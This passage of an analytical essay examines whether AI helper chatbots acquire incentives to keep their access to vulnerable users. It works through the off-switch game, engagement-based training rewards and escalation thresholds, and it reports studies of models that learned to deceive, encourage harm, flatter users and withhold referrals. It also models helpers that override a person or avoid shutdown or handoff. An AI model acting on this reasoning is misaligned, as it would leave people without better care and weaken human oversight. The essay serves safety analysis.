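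Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he denies that he is lucky to have these values just because one can write down the opposite ones. He also shows that the result depends on how a modeller draws the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can roam but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour going in. One can reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being off, but then the number of states was already a poor guide. Similarly, a clinic could give its assistant a hundred pointless ways to sort old sleep records after each handoff. The count would then favour handing over, although nothing about the man's care had changed.

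Gallow also starts from random goals but reaches weaker conclusions. He asks which choices would be rational for a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival. An agent with random desires may well be more likely to play a round of Russian roulette than to take a safe option, if surviving the round brings another choice and the safe option does not. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

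A bias towards options that leave more choices for later would slightly favour keeping access, because the agent faces a new decision every evening if it stays with the man and none after a handoff. But Gallow warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

More recent theory is closer to actual systems but still isn't specifically about helpers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who replaced random goals with goals that an agent could have learned in training. They argue that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown when it meets a new situation. Goals learned in training are far more relevant to a helper than random ones. If the assistant's training never included a handoff, "keep him well" and "keep him well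 while I look after him" would have earned the same reward, and the two goals would first lead to different actions at the first real handoff. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea of instrumental convergence but proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power. The idea predicts behaviour better when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, a situation very different from an assistant deciding whether to message a clinic.

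Much of Thorstad's argument concerns agents that would permanently disempower humanity, and that part doesn't refute the smaller claim about helpers. He grants that most people sometimes pursue money, though very few seek to rule the world. Keeping quiet about a relapse takes no more ambition than wanting to be paid. Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid crude mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. The assistant's choice is harder, because it has good reasons both to keep the man's confidence and to speak up for his safety. A model could understand both reasons and still choose whichever option lets it keep its role.

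The claim about helpers, however, does not depend on goals being random. It concerns what follows from a goal that designers choose on purpose, the man's welfare, under a particular reward and particular beliefs. The objections to Turner and colleagues therefore remove one argument for access protection but do not affect the calculation in the weekly model, whose strength depends on its own assumptions.

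### From a reply to the man's welfare

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a method that starts from the actual objective. One draws an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects, and marks what the agent decides and what it is trying to maximise. For the assistant, a simple diagram has two routes:

reply → rapport → later contact → welfare

reply → welfare

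Tonight's reply can help the man directly, for instance by persuading him to take his tablets. It also affects how he feels about the assistant, and so whether he opens the app next week and how much help he gets.

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* with a thought experiment. Suppose the agent's reply could affect rapport, and could affect everything else only through rapport. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on rapport if, under every optimal policy, the choice of reply would still make a difference to expected welfare. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the objective. Rapport and later contact both lie on such a chain.

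Something can matter to the man's welfare without being on a causal path from the assistant's reply to its objective. The therapist's waiting list affects how he fares, but no reply from the assistant can shorten it. The reply can also change things that don't affect the objective. If good advice happened to make him fond of the assistant's voice, and that fondness affected nothing else, it would grow even though the assistant had no incentive to produce it. Growing attachment among users is therefore poor evidence that a system had a reason to cultivate it.

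A chain of arrows shows only that an incentive is possible. If the man would open the app every evening however he felt about it, the agent would have no incentive to control rapport, but someone who had not yet measured this would draw the same diagram. Everitt and colleagues note that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. It also does not show whether the agent would gain by raising rapport or lowering it, because the definition requires only that influence makes a difference. The table-clearing robot that failed on purpose had an incentive to control trust, for example, and it lowered trust. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive, which concerns what an optimal policy would gain from influencing something, from intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. An incentive to control rapport therefore cannot show whether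 planning, habit, imitation or an instruction produced a clinging message.

Diagrams are most useful for comparing designs before anyone trains a model. Add a third route to the assistant's diagram:

reply → handoff → therapist's care → welfare

If the objective is the man's welfare wherever he is, this route gives the assistant a reason to arrange a good handoff. If the objective is the mood score from the app, the last arrow disappears, and a handoff affects the objective only by ending contact. A programmer could find this mistake by drawing the diagram on paper. Everitt and colleagues apply the method this way to a system that recommends posts, and propose a different objective that gives the system no reason to change its users' opinions.

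### The off-switch game

The diagrams assume the assistant chooses and the man reacts. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person also chooses. A robot wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, propose the plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Let the plan be for the assistant to carry on as the man's main support. Suppose this helps him (+1) with probability 0.9 and harms him (−2) with probability 0.1. Carrying on whatever he says is worth

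0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

If he always judges rightly, he lets the assistant continue when it helps and stops it when it harms. Deferring to him is then worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The extra 0.2 comes from the harm he prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a person who judges rightly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the plan might turn out either good or bad. The robot accepts the off switch because it learns something from the person's decision.

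Now suppose he judges wrongly at rate *e*, whether the assistant is helping or harming. Deferring is worth

0.9(1 − e) − 0.2e = 0.9 − 1.1e

This falls below 0.7 once *e* passes 0.2/1.1, or about 18 per cent. A helper that cares only about his welfare would then override him. The threshold depends heavily on how likely and how serious the helper thinks the harm is:

| Chance that carrying on harms him | Size of the harm | Value of carrying on regardless | Value of deferring to perfect judgement | Error rate above which the helper overrides |
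|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 10% | −5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 36% |
| 1% | −2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |

A helper that is nearly certain of its own worth would overrule almost anyone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the same point, that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot becomes less useful if it has more doubt than the evidence supports.

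Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child a big red off switch. They add that this doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. Helpers, however, often look after people whose reasoning is temporarily impaired or still developing. The man has slept four hours a night for two weeks and stopped taking his tablets. An assistant with no wish to keep its job could reasonably put his error rate above 18 per cent and, out of concern for him, ignore his request that it stop.

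Whether the assistant overrides him also depends on the kind of error he makes. If his only mistake is to dismiss help that is good for him, the assistant overrides him once he does so more than 22 per cent of the time. If his only mistake is to put up with help that harms him, deferring is worth 0.9 − 0.2e, which never falls below 0.7. So in this example, a helper has a reason to override people who are too ready to leave, but not people who trust it too much.

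A real person's error rate is unlikely to stay fixed, because people tend to judge better when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the person allow a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a β near 0 means almost perfect judgement and a large β means nearly random choices. With the assistant's numbers, deferring is worth about 0.79 at β = 0.5 and 0.63 at β = 1, so the assistant would defer to the man in the first case and override him in the second.

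In practice the assistant has to estimate how often the man errs, and it may get this wrong. If he errs 10 per cent of the time but the assistant believes it is 25 per cent, it overrides him and gets him 0.7, when deferring would have got him 0.79. Often the assistant could do better than either by letting someone else decide. A nurse who errs 5 per cent of the time would get him about 0.85. The game leaves out this option because it includes only one human.

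The game also contains only one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An assistant with sleep data could similarly stall a request to leave while it collected another week of data. The robot in the game also has no reward of its own, unlike the learner in Balogh's model. In some training conditions, that learner often switched off its supervisor once its own reward was large compared with the reward for care.

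### When each side knows something the other does not

Even perfect judgement is not enough if the person lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a person and an AI who want exactly the same outcome but see different parts of the situation. In their example, the person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

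| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the AI always asks first but can't say which code it has, the person's best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best plan, the AI runs code without asking half the time, even though the person is fully rational and the AI wants only what she wants.

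Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, the best joint plan can leave every decision to that side. When each side knows something the other doesn't, telling the person more, letting the AI see less, or adding a limited channel for messages can make the AI defer less often in the best joint plan. But if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the person.

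The man and his assistant are in a similar position. He may know that he stopped his tablets because they made him sick, while the assistant may know that his sleep got worse several days earlier. If the assistant showed him the whole record and he could follow it, it would have much less reason to decide for him. An assistant that withholds a warning therefore helps create the ignorance that would justify overriding him. Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, a rational person and no cost to asking, so their result doesn't show how often this would happen over months of care.

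### A chatbot with no lasting goal

All these arguments depend on the helper pursuing a goal, which many chatbots may not do. Gallow asks why an intelligent system must have desires at all, given that most technology performs its tasks without any. A chatbot that starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones has nowhere to keep a plan for next month. The objection therefore largely defeats the claim that such a chatbot would plan to keep its access to the person it helps.

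The argument is weaker for a system that saves notes between conversations. If the assistant reads "he may leave if we mention the clinic" before each evening's talk, the notes can preserve a plan that the model itself does not retain. Training over long periods can also have some of the same effects as a lasting goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that the single decision in their analysis can represent the choice of a whole policy. If training picks the policy that scores best over six months, it can favour a habit of giving replies that keep people coming back, even if the model never plans beyond the current conversation.

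The off-switch game applies even to agents without a lasting goal. A chatbot whose only goal is to get the man safely through tonight has a reason to talk him out of closing the app if it thinks his judgment is poor.

### Welcoming a better carer

One might object that a helper that truly valued the man's welfare would be glad to see someone better take over. This is true in the weekly model, provided the reward still counts his welfare after he moves to the therapist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar result for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under the conditions it examines, the agent will try to bring about its shutdown if it expects a better outcome that way, and will try to prevent it if it expects to do more good by staying on. The paper considers it plausible that many agents would expect to do more good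 by staying on.

So the objection holds for a helper that knows the therapist is better, but it gives no protection from one that wrongly believes it is better itself. Doubt about its own judgement, combined with a reason to trust someone else's, can still restrain such a helper. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the man is better off with it, and the stakes are again +1 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. It should still let the clinic decide, unless it thinks the clinic gets such decisions wrong more than 18 per cent of the time. If it is 99 per cent sure, it will overrule any clinic that it expects to be wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time.

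## How training can reward keeping the person

A helper can learn from training alone to hold on to people, because people who leave, or whom it refers elsewhere, usually stop producing scores. How strongly this favours keeping them depends on what the company records.

| Signal | What the company records | What it misses once the person has left or moved to other care | Habit that training can strengthen |
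|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters compare replies | Which of two replies a rater prefers | Everything after the reply, whether or not the person leaves | Soothing, agreeable replies |
| Users react with a thumb or a heart | Approval from the few who react | All later reactions, including thanks for a referral that worked | Whatever pleases people at that moment |
| Session length or return visits | Whether the person writes again | How the person is doing, since a departure simply counts as a failure | Keeping the conversation going |
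| Rapport score | How warm and trusting the relationship seems | All later scores | Warmth, and avoiding subjects that strain it |
| Welfare over months | Answers to repeated questionnaires | Later answers, unless someone follows people up | Depends on how the company counts missing answers |

### Approval of single replies

Most chatbots are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which paid raters compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more common. The rater is not the person who needs help, so the ratings do not directly reward keeping that person. The ratings can even favour referrals, if the company tells raters to prefer replies that mention a crisis line. But no rater sees what happens weeks later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking a chatbot to interpret ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her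 once that the other person is probably busy is reasonable, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship, and raters judging single replies will not penalise them.

When users give the ratings, the model can often infer from the conversation what kind of person is rating it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of this using simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model. In each round, they collected conversations and retrained the model on those with especially good or bad feedback.

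The experiments used four settings, and the model's behavior changed within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged it, so the model learned to encourage drug use and violence. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed where the user could not see it, and users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that it had booked the ticket. In the third setting, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, so the model learned to leave out the harmful consequences. In the fourth, users had political opinions and liked agreement, so the model learned to agree with extreme views.

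Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. From their background text, these users seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the rest were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group and behave properly with nearly everyone else. It still did so without any statement in the text that the exploitable users were gullible.

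Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training material, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having a second AI remove harmful conversations before training helped in several settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change from the original model. When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A helper's stated concern for the person is therefore poor evidence of why it acts.

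These conversations lasted one or two exchanges and the training rewarded approval, so they don't test whether a model protects its access to a person. They do show that training can lead a model to identify a small, dependent group and treat it differently without anyone asking for this. We can't infer from the simulation how many real users reward harmful replies, because Williams and colleagues wrote that behaviour into it.

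A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this reward and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, which matters for helpers because they depend on such memory. OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among the risks, but does not report that the model discouraged people from leaving or from seeking other help.

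In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a program on a million examples to predict when users of the company's chatbot would attach a heart emoji to a reply. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies get one. They used the program's predictions as a reward in training, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 per cent when this reward had a small weight and by 28 per cent when it had a larger one. Internal scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

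The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to stay. If the share of replies that earned a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. A rating of single replies was therefore already a proxy for retention. But when the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model learned to earn them by saying goodbye instead of prolonging the chat. It kept closing conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to end a chat on a warm note.

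The heart predictor also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Advice to call the clinic could be scored lower for the same reason. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the worst of this bias, but that helped little, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

### Return visits and the choice between versions

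Other signals reward contact directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a thirty-day trial in which separate groups of new users talked to chatbots with different reward models, or with none. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third combined the two. Users left more slowly when the chatbot had a reward model. The model that predicted continuation lengthened conversations much more than the one that predicted accepted replies.

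Training most directly leads to clinging when the reward model scores each reply by the chance of another message. If the man recovering from depression tells such a chatbot, "Thanks, I'm going to ring my sister," and stops writing, the reply that persuaded him counts as a failure, whereas one that left him with another worry to talk about would count as a success.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success and says that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who opens an app every evening may find it useful, or may have stopped calling anyone else. The post does not say that return visits serve as a training reward, but they could still influence the models if OpenAI uses them to help decide which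 version to release.

The flattering GPT-4o update reached the public partly because OpenAI relied on the small group of users who tried it and seemed to like it, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Its automated tests also looked good, but its release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI later called the release decision wrong and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. At Meta, the heart predictor's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the hearts that each version earned in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the predictor, together with other checks, to stop releases that would do worse.

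Repeated choices of this kind add up. Suppose a company tests five versions of a helper each month, and the share of users who return varies between them by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the best of the five will be about 1.16 points above the mean. If each winner becomes the starting point for the next five, the share of users who return will rise by about 14 points in a year, provided that the tests are accurate and there is still room to improve. Some of that gain may come from better help. The rest can come, without anyone at the company noticing, from anything else that brings people back, such as saying goodbye a little more sadly or waiting longer to suggest seeing a doctor.

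Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed in simple experiments that selection can produce behaviour that ordinary training does not. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score, and *hidden* if the learning method would never learn to exploit it. In one experiment, an agent chose at every step whether to cooperate with its own future self. Cooperating reduced its reward by 0.5 at the current step and increased it by 1 at the next. The agent's discount factor was 0, meaning that only the current step's reward counted, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

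The researchers then used *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this method the agents often cooperated, especially when the population was large. Copies that happened to cooperate were collecting the reward from their earlier cooperation when they were compared with the others, so they were kept and copied, even though each was still as short-sighted as before.

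A company that compares versions of its helper and keeps the best does something similar. Its engineers may train the model only on single replies, so that future contact has no value in the reward, and then pick versions by how many users are still there after a month. Picking versions this way favors long-term contact even though the training reward did not include it.

The score can also improve because the users change. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service that tries to predict which articles people will click. Readers become more loyal when they see something they like and less loyal when they don't, so the service can raise its accuracy by losing readers who are hard to predict. The audience usually ended up as a single type of reader. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted readers' interests further.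 Only learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent showed this extra effect, so weak systems may not show a problem that stronger ones have.

A helper's average score can also rise because dissatisfied people leave. If people who want blunt advice leave in the first week and people who want reassurance stay, the company sees happier users and has more examples of reassurance to train on. The next version is then a worse fit for the people who left.

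Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that had put effort into one group of users would no longer be with them when the benefit came. This largely worked in the simple experiments but failed in the news simulation. None of their systems cared for anyone or used language. The experiments are relevant to how companies choose between versions of a product, but only indirectly to what any particular helper has learned.

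### Rapport as part of the reward

Designers of therapy chatbots have a legitimate reason to reward rapport, since patients of human therapists tend to do better when the relationship is good. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations of 0.22 to 0.26 between the quality of the relationship and the outcome, which means the relationship is associated with only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. A high rapport score is therefore a weak sign that a person is getting better.

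Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years. Nearly 63 per cent ranked empathy as the most important quality in a therapist. The researchers turned some of the answers into patient profiles, then had GPT-5 play those patients and rank replies to posts from mental health forums. They used the rankings to train separate reward models for empathy, safety, active listening, support for self-motivated change, patient autonomy, and trust and rapport.

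The clearest trade-off is between empathy and safety. A model trained on empathy alone won 93.6 per cent of its comparisons with other models on empathy, but only 47.8 per cent on safety. A model trained for both won 77.6 per cent on empathy and 62.6 per cent on safety. These figures are win rates against other models, not the percentage of replies that were empathetic or safe. The empathy-only model still ranked above the untrained one on safety, but it missed most of the improvement that training for both could achieve.

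Beikzadeh and colleagues did not train a model on rapport alone, so any harm from doing that is unknown. The simulated patients liked the version trained on all six qualities best, and six licensed clinicians also preferred it to the untrained model. Its lead over the untrained model on safety, 52.3 against 46.8 per cent, was small enough to be chance. Training for more goals seems to have left less training for safety. Each comparison covered a single reply, and the researchers did not measure symptoms or the relationship over time.

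Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, scored whole sessions instead. Their chatbot talks to a simulated patient for ten turns, five on each side. Another AI then rates it from 0 to 6 on nine skills from a scale that supervisors use for human therapists. It also checks for four kinds of violation: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a serious problem with everyday functioning. The reward is

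R = Σ wᵢ(sᵢ/6) − Σ λⱼvⱼ

where sᵢ is the score for each skill and wᵢ its weight, vⱼ is 1 if the chatbot commits violation *j* and 0 if it does not, and λⱼ is the size of the penalty. One of the nine skills is interpersonal effectiveness, for which the judging AI considers how good the therapeutic relationship was.

Training raised the average skill score of a small model from 0.10 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to human experts, and lowered its average violation rate from 0.38 to 0.20. Huang and colleagues then removed the penalties and used the judging AI to compare the results:

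| Version | Average skill | Understanding the patient | Relationship | Crises missed | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Trained with penalties | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Trained without penalties | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The chatbot trained without penalties scored as well as the penalized version on the relationship and better on understanding, but it missed seven times as many crises. The violation rates are all round tenths, which suggests about ten test sessions, so the rise from 0.60 to 0.70 may reflect a single conversation. The gap between 0.70 and 0.10 is harder to explain by chance. Evidently, a separate penalty can teach a model to act on danger when a reward for warm and skilful listening doesn't.

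However, missing a crisis in these sessions cannot help the chatbot keep the patient. The simulated patient cannot quit, and a better relationship does not lead to more sessions. The reward covers only one conversation, whatever the chatbot says about going to a hospital.

That would change if a company scored rapport every week and added up the scores. In the weekly model, the therapist helps the man by 0.2 units a week more than the assistant does. Suppose the reward still counts his welfare after the handoff, but also includes a bonus for each week of good rapport with the assistant. Any bonus above 0.2 units a week makes keeping him worth more than handing him over. At 0.3, keeping him is worth 26 and handing him over is worth 24. The bonus turns rapport from a means to his welfare into a goal in itself, and the assistant can meet that goal only by staying with him.

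### Welfare over months

In an August 2026 position paper, Anderson and colleagues argue that the problem starts with training on short-term signals. They say providers should offer at least one mode, open to anyone who chooses it, that has been trained and tested for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. People trust mentors and therapists who are willing to tell them unwelcome things, but training on immediate approval does little to reward this in a model. Users of this mode would choose between a concierge, a collaborator and a coach. The model would briefly explain any pushback, and users could overrule it.

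The paper sets out three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second uses a program to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third compares whole series of conversations by their results, such as whether people later regret what they did. Anderson and colleagues also propose using established questionnaires to follow up days or weeks later with people who agree to it. They concede that such data are sparse, noisy and sensitive, but argue that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny.

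As in the weekly model, a longer horizon gives lasting benefits more weight, but it also makes access more valuable to a helper whose reward stops when contact ends. It increases the gain from a good handoff in the same proportion. If the assistant still earns reward for the man after he moves to the therapist, it gains 0.2 units at γ = 0.5 and 19.8 units at γ = 0.99 by handing him over next week. A longer horizon therefore strengthens whichever incentive the records create, and much depends on what happens to the records of people who leave.

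Suppose 100 people use the assistant. Eighty are steady at 6 out of 10, and twenty are relapsing. If the assistant calls in the clinic, the twenty move to therapists, stop using the app after a last answer of 3, and reach 7 within six months. If it stays silent, they keep using the app and are at 4 after six months. The company then calculates the average:

| What the company does about people who left | Average if the assistant calls the clinic | Average if it stays silent | Training favours |
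|---|---|---|---|
| Asks them anyway | 6.2 | 5.6 | Calling the clinic |
| Leaves them out | 6.0 | 5.6 | Calling the clinic |
| Counts them as 0 | 4.8 | 5.6 | Silence |
| Uses their last answer | 5.4 | 5.6 | Silence |

Using the last answer penalizes the assistant for the relapse and gives it no credit for the recovery, because people tend to be at their worst when someone refers them on. Leaving missing people out gives the right result here for a bad reason. It rewards the assistant for losing people who are doing badly and keeping those who are doing well. The assistant would score the same 6.0 if it drove the twenty away and nobody helped them. If those twenty had instead recovered to 9 and no longer needed the app, the average would be 6.0 if the assistant let them go and 6.6 if it held on to them.

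Many training methods learn from individual conversations instead of averages. The model learns nothing from a conversation with no later outcome, so this signal cannot make even an excellent referral more common. A program that predicts eventual outcomes has the same gap. If it was trained only on results for people who stayed, it may treat signs of continued use as signs of recovery. Anderson and colleagues note that *potential-based shaping*, a standard way of turning a late reward into more frequent ones, does not change which behaviour is best. It would therefore preserve any mistake in how the late reward treats a handoff.

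Voluntary follow-up also introduces a selection effect, because people who like the assistant are probably more willing to answer questions about it months later than people who deleted it in anger or now see a therapist. To remove the reward for keeping people, a company would need to keep asking those who left and give their answers equal weight.

We can still only reason about how a helper trained on such data would behave. Anderson and colleagues make a proposal but do not train a model, and Huang and colleagues leave long-term outcomes to later work. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and it added in its August post that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. OpenAI does not say in either post what data this involves, and a person can be satisfied for years with a helper that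 keeps him from better care.

Williams and colleagues came closest to testing longer horizons when they tried training over up to ten steps instead of one or two. They saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but the training was unstable, and they thought their method was too weak to optimise over that many steps. Ten steps of simulated chat also involve far less interaction than six months of evening talks.

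## Withholding escalation to other people

How unsure should the assistant be before it messages the clinic? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive an exact answer from two costs. An agent makes a judgement that has probability p of being right. If it acts on that judgement, it risks an error that costs c_w, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c_w. If it escalates, a person has to spend time and effort worth c_ℓ. Escalating is cheaper whenever

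p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w

Suppose the assistant judges that the man can manage without the clinic. A call from the nurse does 1 unit of harm, in her lost time and his annoyance, and wrongly leaving her out does 4. The assistant should therefore message the clinic if it is less than 75 per cent (1 − 1/4) sure that he can manage.

If the assistant also expects to lose 1 unit of its own future reward by bringing in the nurse, its total loss from escalating is 2 units, and the threshold drops to 50 per cent. If it expects to lose 3 units of future reward, the total loss from escalating equals the loss from the error. The threshold is then 0, and the assistant never escalates, even when it is certain that he is relapsing. In the weekly model, the expected loss of 2.85 units gives a threshold just under 4 per cent.

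Part of the lost access may be a real loss to the man, and the calculation should include that part. If his sister and a nurse would take over most of the help, his expected loss is only 0.285 units, and the right threshold is about 68 per cent. Escalation, unlike a warning given to the man alone, also tells somebody else that he needs help. This makes it less likely that he leaves and nobody takes over, which was the case that justified silence in the weekly model.

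The rule assumes that the person who takes over always decides correctly. If the clinic makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, the threshold falls by 5 points, from 75 to 70 per cent. So a helper can have an honest reason to escalate less when the available service is poor.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that an agent that overrates its chance of being right by some amount lowers its effective threshold by the same amount. With costs of 1 and 4, an assistant that overrates itself by 25 points stops escalating at 50 per cent, exactly like one with an access value of 1. The two come apart when the stakes change:

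| Cost of an error (escalating costs 1) | Correct threshold | Access value of 1 | Access value of 3 | Overconfident by 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% | Never escalates | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| 40 | 97.5% | 95% | 90% | 72.5% |

A fixed access value matters less as errors become more serious, while overconfidence does the same damage at every level of seriousness. An assistant with an access value of 3 would call for help in most of the emergencies where it should, but would never suggest a therapist for a moderate problem. A developer who tested it only on emergencies could miss this fault. The access value may not stay fixed, though, because a hospital admission is more likely to end the evening talks than a nurse's phone call is.

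### How models escalate when they have nothing to lose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight language models on four ordinary office tasks. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model saw it again and chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

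The prompt usually included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received their loans. The researchers varied the hint to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

The thresholds ranged from about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100 means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The smaller of two Qwen models had a threshold of 56 per cent and the larger 81, whereas OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-5-nano, had a threshold 38 points above that of GPT-5-mini. These results give little basis for predicting how newer and stronger models behave.

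These results do not test access as a motive, because the models had no continuing role and no user could leave them for escalating. But the low thresholds are a reason to be cautious about inferring a motive from escalation rates. With penalties of 1 and 4, an access value of about 0.9 would produce a threshold of 53 per cent, and GPT-5-mini had that threshold with no access to protect.

To infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and found the hinted accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while their average accuracy ranged from 75 to 80 per cent. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate was only 2 points too high overall, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and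 up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A helper could similarly look well calibrated on average while being too cautious about sleep problems and too confident about suicide risk.

The researchers then tried to move the models towards the right threshold for costs of 1 and 4. They scored each decision as correct if the model escalated below 75 per cent accuracy and acted above it:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
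|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Also told that an error costs four times as much as escalating | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Given more reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

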